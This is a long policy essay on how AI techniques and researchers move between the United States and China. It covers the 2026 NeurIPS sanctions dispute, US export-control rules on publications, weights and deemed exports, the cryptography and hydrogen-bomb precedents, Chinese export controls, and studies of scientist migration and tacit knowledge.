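Co-authors can learn more from each other than their paper contains, because they share drafts, unfinished code and failed experiments. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* examined the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and found 141, about 3%, with authors from both American and Chinese institutions. That is a small share for a conference at which the two countries are the largest contributors, though WIRED presents it as a surprising amount of collaboration between rivals.

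Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that this collaboration peaked in 2019 and has since declined, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Mengye Ren of New York University told the magazine that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

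Researchers in the two countries can keep reading each other's papers even as they co-author fewer. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so American researchers who ignored Chinese work would miss a large part of the research that others build on. The increase is a poor guide to who is ahead, however, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold many of their best techniques, and citation counts don't include unpublished work. American developers still produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese developers.

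Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) describes an index of AI research in which mainland China concentrates most heavily on popular topics and the United States covers a wider range. If the two countries stopped exchanging research, Chinese researchers might miss American work on less popular topics, while Americans would lose access to the work of many people studying the same problems.

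### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 NeurIPS nearly closed part of this exchange by accident. China had just become the conference's largest source of papers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* lists Tsinghua University as the most common author affiliation at the 2025 conference, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

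On 23 March NeurIPS, which an American foundation runs, published a handbook saying that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers several lists. NeurIPS had meant a list that includes terrorist groups and drug traffickers, but the tool also covers a much less strict one, which restricts American investment in companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional body, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference and to stop reviewing for it, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, a reviewer since 2020, declined to review.

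The conference backed down after four days. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The China Computer Federation accepted this, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. The China Association for Science and Technology, a larger and more influential body that had stopped funding travel to the conference, did not accept it and still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his colleagues would submit nothing, for fear of looking "politically incorrect" at home.

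The rule would have been a poor way to slow China down, because it restricted the flow of research in the wrong direction. It barred Huawei from presenting its research to Americans but did not stop Huawei's engineers from reading American papers, which NeurIPS puts online for free. Huawei could also have kept posting its own work on arXiv. Its researchers would have lost expert criticism, prestige and the chance to meet people, including possible recruits.

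Commey's model gives a rough idea of how little such a ban would delay a follower. If a technique can arrive through several independent channels, each with a constant chance of delivering it, the average wait is one divided by the sum of their rates. Suppose preprints alone would deliver a technique in a month on average (a rate of 12 a year) and conferences alone in six months (a rate of two a year).

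Both open: 1/(12 + 2) of a year, about 26 days

Conferences closed: 1/12 of a year, about 30 days

Preprints closed: 1/2 of a year, about six months

These rates are invented, and the channels aren't really independent, since the same researchers use both. But closing a slow channel achieves little while a fast one remains open, and that result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

The dispute did more to encourage Chinese institutions to build alternatives. Within weeks, national scientific bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive, according to The Wire China. The Association for Science and Technology did not need an export law to discourage its scientists from taking part, because it could use money and career credit. This would matter to American developers if good Chinese papers began to appear only in Chinese and at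 domestic conferences, but there is little sign of that so far.

The evidence on whether Chinese researchers stayed away is weak. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions* notes that mainland China and Hong Kong supplied over half of the accepted papers at ICLR, another major conference, and infers that political tension has not deterred them. But researchers had submitted those papers in the autumn of 2025, before the dispute began. IJCAI, a general AI conference, offers slightly better evidence. The China Computer Federation had lowered IJCAI's official ranking, yet Chinese researchers still submitted more papers than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending.

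The 2026 organising committee of NeurIPS includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The programme for the December meeting, at the TikTok Entertainment Centre in Sydney, lists a talk by Tie-Yan Liu of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing on how AI systems can learn from experience in industry. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first invited speaker at the main venue to come from a mainland Chinese university or research institute. His team's work includes a project in which 300 AI agents spent two months on the later training of a model with about 400 billion parameters.

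## Legal limits on publication and code

The NeurIPS organisers were worried about sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people and institutions. Export controls, the American rules on sending technology abroad, mostly don't cover published research. A researcher in California can post a new training method online without permission, even knowing that people in Beijing will read it the same day. Governments have more control over finished models and over methods that a company keeps to itself.

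### What American export law leaves out

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, provided the aim is to publish it.

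Even specialists have misjudged the legal limits. In 2019, after Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the IEEE, an association of engineers, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

Research intended for publication gets a similar exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies it to work "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions on publishing, as does a company that decides to keep a result proprietary.

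A frontier lab's secret training recipe can fall under export law until the lab publishes it. The government can therefore use the regulations to stop an American company from giving the recipe privately to a Chinese customer, but not to stop the company from publishing it.

The exclusion for published material has two exceptions: some encryption software, and computer files that a machine tool can use to make a gun. The Commerce Department added the gun files in 2020 by amending its own regulations. It could try to add model weights or training code in the same way, and the courts would then have to decide whether that violated the First Amendment.

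### Telling a foreign colleague

Under the deemed-export rule, sharing a technique with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, and treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a design or talking with them can be a release, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*. People with American citizenship or permanent residence are exempt, as are some refugees.

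The rule has rarely restricted the sharing of AI techniques. Whether a release needs a licence depends on the technology and the recipient, and the Commerce Department's control list covers technology for making advanced chips but not general methods of training language models. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory can therefore usually learn the full training method without a licence.

Whether sharing a technique requires a licence can depend more on who receives it than on what it is. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company anything subject to US export regulations. An American developer would need one to give Zhipu an unpublished training method, but not to publish the method online.

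### Putting weights on the control list

That same month the Biden administration tried to control finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally approve exports to 18 allies and refuse them elsewhere. The rule did not restrict customers from using a model over the internet, and it exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or those allied countries.

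The bureau explained why it had chosen to restrict weights rather than architecture and code. Developers often publish their architecture and code, and a rival can work out much of what they leave out. But a rival that had both would still need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model, and the same rule restricted chip sales. Stolen weights would give the rival the finished model immediately, and one theft could lead to copies all over the world.

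Open weights were exempt too. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. If a Chinese laboratory had released a more capable open model, some closed American models could therefore have become exempt.

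One weakness of the rule was that more efficient techniques could let developers train equally capable models while staying below its compute threshold. If techniques become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that, both well below the threshold. The bureau acknowledged that "proprietary algorithmic advances" had helped closed models stay ahead of open ones, but it placed no controls on the advances themselves. It said it would consider better measures of capability than compute.

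On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the whole framework, so nobody found out how well the control would have worked. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials not to enforce the framework and promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. A year later, the analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was still not enforcing the controls on models.

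### A letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the requirement as covering any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after the company had added safeguards.

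Lawyers disagreed about whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department might reply that access makes distillation possible. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many of its members doubted that existing law covered it.

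The part about employees matters more for the spread of techniques, and its legal basis is stronger because employees work directly with model weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the cleanest fit for export law. He warns that such an order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos two weeks later, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department can therefore cut a laboratory off from its foreign researchers at a few hours' notice, at least until a court objects.

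### Secret patents and the hydrogen bomb

The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, including research it funds on terms that give it ownership or control, but it cannot simply classify a discovery that a private company made with its own money. Two American laws apply to privately developed ideas, though neither fits AI well.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and an inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at once. But the law applies only to people who apply for a patent. Someone who posts a method online gives the patent office no chance to intervene, and a laboratory that wants to keep a method secret has little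 reason to file for a patent.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, restricting "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, whether people worked it out themselves or got it elsewhere. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it.

The government tested this power in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had used public documents and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge reluctantly forbade publication, reasoning that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour might be impossible to undo. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government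 dropped the case, and Morland's article came out in November.

The government had stopped one magazine from publishing the information for six months, but it had come out anyway. No appeal court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would be much harder to write. Fairly few people worked on bomb design, most of them with clearances, and the information had few other uses. A method that makes a model better at planning attacks will often also make it better at writing ordinary software, and thousands of people without clearances work on such methods.

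### The fight over cryptography

The closest precedent for controlling AI techniques is cryptography, the design of codes. Until the 1970s, governments did most of this work. Then academics at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. In July 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, warned the IEEE that presenting such work at international meetings might violate arms export rules. The researchers took legal advice and presented their work anyway.

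The NSA then asked for cooperation. Its director, Bobby Inman, argued that some papers could damage national security. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, dissented. In 1978 the patent office had put a secrecy order on his cipher device, then lifted it after he and his university protested.

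A voluntary scheme works only if everyone who has the paper complies. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

During the 1990s the argument moved from papers to software. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually get permission to export only weak versions, typically with keys of 40 bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try:

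40-bit key: 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion possibilities

128-bit key: 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many

In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to decrypt a message protected by a 40-bit key, using idle time on computers he had access to.

The controls did not stop the export of printed code. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing source code printed in the book. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had already spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case without charges. For a later version, his company printed the source code as a set of books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

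Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In May 1999, a panel of appeal judges agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The appeal court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but they never did because the government changed its rules in January 2000. That April, another appeal court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open how far the government could regulate it.

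The new rules let companies export most strong encryption after a single review, and let programmers publish open-source encryption after notifying the government. Bernstein's early victories had helped bring about the change, as had software companies that were losing foreign customers. A 1999 survey by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the controls were no longer keeping foreigners from getting encryption.

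The controls didn't stop the knowledge from spreading, and Woodward and Rogoyski call them a failure. But the controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, because American companies often shipped a weak version abroad. Some software still supported the weak settings in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force secure websites to use them. A government that only wanted to slow its rivals for a few years might count the delay as a partial success, though the weakness hurt its own citizens too.

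### How far AI resembles cryptography

A paper on training a model is as easy to copy as a paper on a cipher, but using it can take far more computing power. In 1995, anyone with a home computer could run the encryption program PGP at full strength. DeepSeek published its methods for V3 in detail, but repeating the training run on 64 chips of the kind it used would take about five years.

The scarcity of chips therefore provides much of the control that export law could not provide over encryption, and the 2025 rule on weights was based on this assumption. Scarcity limits what a follower can build with a technique, but not its ability to learn the technique. Some techniques are also cheap to try, as the Berkeley experiment with DeepSeek's reasoning method showed.

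Commercial interests have also changed since the 1990s, when academics wanted to publish and software companies wanted to sell, so both fought the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their training methods secret, so a law requiring them to do so would change little for them. The opposition would come from universities and from companies that benefit from open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2026 that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese open models that are cheaper than American ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

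The free-speech precedents would probably protect AI papers most and model weights least. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that people read and write source code. Nobody can read a trillion parameters, so a court might treat weights as a machine rather than as speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because of what the program did. No court has yet decided a comparable case about weights. If this reading is right, the government has the most legal power over finished models and the least over the techniques that help a rival make its next model.

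### China's export catalogue

China has its own list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The rules cover transfers made through trade, investment or technical cooperation. They don't fit free publication very well, and Chinese laboratories have kept releasing papers and weights.

In August 2020 China added AI technologies to the restricted part of its technology export list. One was "personalised information push services based on data analysis", meaning recommendation algorithms. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok depends on a recommendation algorithm, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell that algorithm. In 2023 the Ministry of Commerce confirmed that a sale would involve exporting technology and said it would firmly oppose a forced one. When a mostly non-Chinese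 group of investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the new company rather than selling it.

Beijing went after Manus even though the company had already left China. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Its founders started the business in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with China's rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. The authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. It did so under its power to review foreign investment on security grounds, not under the export catalogue.

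Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so Beijing was probably protecting a team and its know-how more than any secret algorithm. With the order, Beijing also warned other founders that moving to Singapore would not put them beyond its reach.

So far the Chinese government has mainly blocked foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies and their technology, while letting the companies give their models away. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future releases, for instance after someone used a Chinese model in an attack on Chinese interests. It would face fewer obstacles than the US government, because a Chinese company could hardly expect to win a case like Bernstein's. A handful of companies make the leading models, and officials could privately tell them to stop publishing, though foreign developers would keep everything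 they had already downloaded.

### Recent proposals in Washington

American proposals since 2025 have mostly targeted collaboration and models rather than papers. The broadest was a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, which would have banned exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there, and barred American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese partners. The Senate did not vote on it that year.

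Later in 2025 the House attached a narrower measure, the SAFE Research Act, to its annual defence bill. It would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with institutions linked to China and other rival states. Universities and hundreds of academics objected, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill. This approach avoids much of the free-speech problem because the government would withhold funding rather than forbid publication. China's Association for Science and Technology used a similar approach to discourage its scientists from going to NeurIPS.

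In June 2026 an executive order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The next month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", meaning copying American models. Fedasiuk says officials supported open-source software even while they made such threats.

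### Two occasions when science was cut off

Governments and scientists have closed these channels before, on a much larger scale, and economists have measured some of the effects.

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary lost most contact with colleagues in Britain, France and later the United States. Journals arrived late or not at all. After the war, the victors' academies excluded the losers from international conferences and associations, and the formal boycott lasted until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied how the split affected research on both sides.

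The study looked at where the best work in each field had come from before the war, as judged by later citations. It then compared scientists who had relied mainly on leading research from abroad with those who had relied mainly on leading research from home. If the loss of contact did harm, the first group should have suffered more. Simply comparing output before and after 1914 would not have isolated this effect, because the war itself disrupted science.

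Scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less Nobel-nominated research, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The comparison removes the war's general damage only if that damage fell equally on both groups, which is plausible but hard to prove.

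The difference between the top 1% and the top 3% is the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that losing a few outstanding papers does more harm than losing many good ones. American frontier labs may already have caused a similar loss for everyone else by withholding their best techniques. But the boycott is an imperfect guide to what a government could do now, because Chinese engineers can read almost anything that Americans post online, while German chemists in 1916 had no comparable access to British journals.

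*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) examines the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued on about 11,200 patent applications during the Second World War, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their work or applying for patents abroad. The office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so Gross could compare inventions and fields that had been under secrecy with others that had not.

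The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also did lasting harm at home. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect persisted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the secrecy ended. Fewer inventors built on the secret inventions, and it was harder to turn them into products.

In 1942 the patent office had advantages in keeping inventions secret that no government has with AI techniques. Inventors brought their work to it because they wanted patents, so officials could read an invention before the public did. The country was at war, and the government that had asked for secrecy was also the main customer for radar. AI developers do not have to show a new training method to any office before using or publishing it, and several of the best developers work in China.

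## Researchers who move, return or stay in touch

When AI researchers change employers, they take with them much that their old laboratory never wrote down. A secrecy order can prevent an invention from being published, but the inventor still knows how it works. Most such moves are legal. The US government has tried to limit them mainly by making it harder to enter and stay in the country. The Chinese government has recently begun to make leaving China more difficult.

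### What a person brings that a paper does not

Papers mostly report what worked, but someone who has spent years in a laboratory also remembers what failed. Suppose a team has twenty ideas for improving its training recipe and doesn't know which one works. If it tests them in random order, it will need an average of 10.5 experiments, or (20 + 1)/2, to find the right one. A newcomer whose experience rules out fifteen of the ideas cuts the average to three. Needing fewer experiments matters most to a developer with few chips, and it would matter to every developer under a compute cap.

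Newcomers also bring contacts. They know who can answer a question and which former colleagues might be persuaded to join them.

To study how a laboratory skill spreads, Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and then announced it. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler versions could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found no laboratory that had got one working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who had a working laser, usually over an extended period. Advice from a middleman who had never built one did not help.

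MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar case about the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using historical records and interviews with weapons designers. They summarised it in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave the work top priority, and they set out to copy the design. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, but the designers also had to develop practical skills that Fuchs's documents couldn't give them.

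Britain also took longer to build a bomb than the original American project had, although several British scientists had worked on that project. This suggests a limit to how much knowledge people can take with them. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, and the few scientists who returned to Britain knew only parts of the work. A laboratory that hires one or two people from a rival similarly gains only part of what the rival knows.

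Know-how can also disappear where it began. In the mid-1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear bomb designers, and that the number was falling. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons. Something like this happened in the 2000s, when the United States tried to make more Fogbank, a secret warhead material. The old workers had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended, without anyone knowing it, on an impurity that the modern process removed.

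AI developers can probably rebuild lost skills faster than nuclear weapon designers. They can run a small experiment in hours, and much of their practical knowledge ends up in software, which a company keeps when the programmer leaves. Their knowledge also goes out of date sooner. So although the history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that documents alone aren't enough to pass on a technique, it is a poor basis for estimating how many years the lack of an expert would delay an AI laboratory.

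### Soviet scientists in America

The economist Ina Ganguli used the collapse of the Soviet Union to measure how much ideas move with people. Before 1991, American scientists had little access to Soviet papers, and few could read Russian. In an early draft of her study, *Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli, 2012), she identified 809 Russian scientists who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002. She paired papers the migrants had published in the 1980s with similar papers by Russians who had not moved, matched partly on how often other scientists had cited them until then. If migrants bring ideas with them, Americans should start citing the migrants' old papers more often than the matched ones. She left out citations by the migrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

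Citations to the migrants' papers rose after they moved. The increase was statistically significant but small, and it lasted only a few years. In the published version, *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), Ganguli also found that citations to Soviet work grew in the American cities and fields where more migrants had arrived.

The design is persuasive because the papers existed whether or not their authors moved, so a new citation probably reflects the author's presence. But scientists may have been more likely to move if Americans were about to take an interest in their subject, and matching on past citations can't fully rule that out.

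In *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, Ganguli (2014) reports that most of the increase in citations went to papers that scientists already cited often, and that the increase was larger for work Americans could already get, for instance in translated journals. The migrants seem to have helped people notice and understand papers they could have read anyway. American and Chinese AI researchers already read each other's papers, so a newcomer probably adds less in this way. But citations to old papers don't measure the spread of unpublished knowledge, which a frontier lab would most like to keep to itself.

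Spreading an idea also doesn't guarantee that its recipients will produce more. Borjas and Doran, in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, studied the same migration and found little evidence that scientists already in the United States became more productive. In mathematics, Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less. Competition for jobs and journal space probably explains part of that decline, and such competition would be a smaller problem in a fast-growing industry.

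### Moves within one city

AI know-how moves most often between laboratories in the same country. California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so an engineer can leave one San Francisco laboratory on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday. The engineer must still keep the old employer's trade secrets, but will remember which experiments failed.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes data on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein program AlphaFold, left within a day of each other in June. Shazeer went to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic. When staff move between companies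 like this, a technique that one American laboratory keeps secret from China is unlikely to stay secret from other American laboratories for long.

Zeki, the firm that compiled the data, noticed that DeepMind lost staff around the time it tightened its rules on publishing. Zeki's researchers say the rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions for research-minded staff. DeepMind's staff also cited other reasons, including pay and low morale, so the rules may have had little to do with the departures. But if the rules did drive people out, DeepMind kept some papers from its competitors while losing the researchers who wrote them to those competitors.

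Non-compete clauses are stronger elsewhere. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind bound some of its British staff for up to a year. Chinese law lets a company bind senior and technical employees for up to two years if it pays them compensation. If techniques become three times as efficient each year, a recipe remembered from a year ago needs about three times as much compute as the current one. A good sense of which experiments to try probably stays useful for longer.

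Researchers can move from an American company to a Chinese one without relocating. In November 2024 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan were building AI teams in Silicon Valley and trying to hire from American rivals. The deemed-export rule still applies, but it rarely covers methods of training language models.

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and many of its staff later ran or founded Chinese AI companies. In 2015, four of its researchers published ResNet, a design that made very deep neural networks practical to train. One of them, Kaiming He, moved to Facebook in California, and the other three went to Chinese companies.

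### Going home

The best-known data on where AI researchers live come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo published in 2020 and repeated for 2022. It sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS and counted each as coming from the country where they took their first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the tracker's figures.

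| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working at a US institution | 59% | 42% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |

The American share could fall like this even if nobody left, because Chinese institutions were submitting many more good papers. A conference sample also misses researchers whose employers don't let them publish. The table is a reasonable measure of academic strength in the two countries, but it provides little evidence about who is moving between them.

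Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who had been working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. If the 100 were a random sample of such researchers, the true share who went to China would probably be between 5% and 18%. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years.

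The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2. Moonshot publishes much of its method and releases its models' weights, so American developers have since gained some of the benefit of his work.

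Several senior people have made the same move from frontier labs. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025, after about 17 years, to lead research on ByteDance's models. The Vietnamese site index.vn also names Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent, and Zhou Hao, who went from DeepMind to Alibaba. These are ordinary career moves by people with rare skills. It is hard to tell how much any of them sped up their new employer's work, because hundreds of other people worked on the same models.

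The site reports that more than 30 AI researchers left the United States for China within twelve months. That would be a sharp rise if only a few left in earlier years, but it is small compared with the 20,900 people in Zeki's data. The site reports that the share of Tsinghua engineering students applying for American doctorates fell from 50% to 20%, though it gives inconsistent dates for the drop. Sheehan and Zhuang see other signs that more young Chinese researchers are staying at home. Chinese companies can now offer them frontier work in their own language, which few could do a decade ago. Fortune (2025) reports that some graduates of American universities were applying to Chinese start-ups because it had become uncertain whether they could stay in the United States.

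### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese developer can do a lot with researchers who never left China. In April 2025, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the 223 people behind the company's first five papers. About 24% had ties to American institutions, and 63% of those had spent only one year in the United States.

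A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, including the one on DeepSeek-V4, and raised the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been at an American institution at some point. Those 80 were the most cited group, and most now work in China.

The update concludes that the United States struggles to keep the people it trains, because 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But the study began with people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. It leaves out almost everyone who trained in America, stayed there and never worked with the company, so it can't show what share of Chinese researchers go home. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of ten in a hundred is better evidence on that point, at least for people already established in 2019.

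The finding about people who trained only in China is stronger, and a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to slow China down with visa restrictions. American immigration rules could not have stopped these 145 people from learning American techniques in the United States, because they never went there. They could still learn from papers and from colleagues who had been abroad.

### Keeping in touch

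Researchers who stay abroad may still send knowledge home. In 2008 the economist William Kerr used names on patents to infer inventors' ethnicity and showed that inventors abroad cited American inventors of their own ethnicity roughly 30% to 50% more often than they cited other American inventors. Friends and former classmates evidently pay more attention to each other's work. A Chinese engineer in California may keep in touch with friends at companies in Beijing and Hangzhou through a university alumni association and several groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service.

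*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) describes how the Chinese government encourages scientists abroad to return or stay in touch. Hannas and Chang count about two dozen large Chinese-American professional associations, some claiming more than 10,000 members, that work with Chinese consulates to find partners and investment. Hundreds of government programmes, of which Thousand Talents is the best known, pay scientists abroad to return for a year or more, or to keep their foreign job and send information to China under a "two bases" arrangement. Hannas and Chang judge that the main practices are legal, though nobody outside China monitors many of them.

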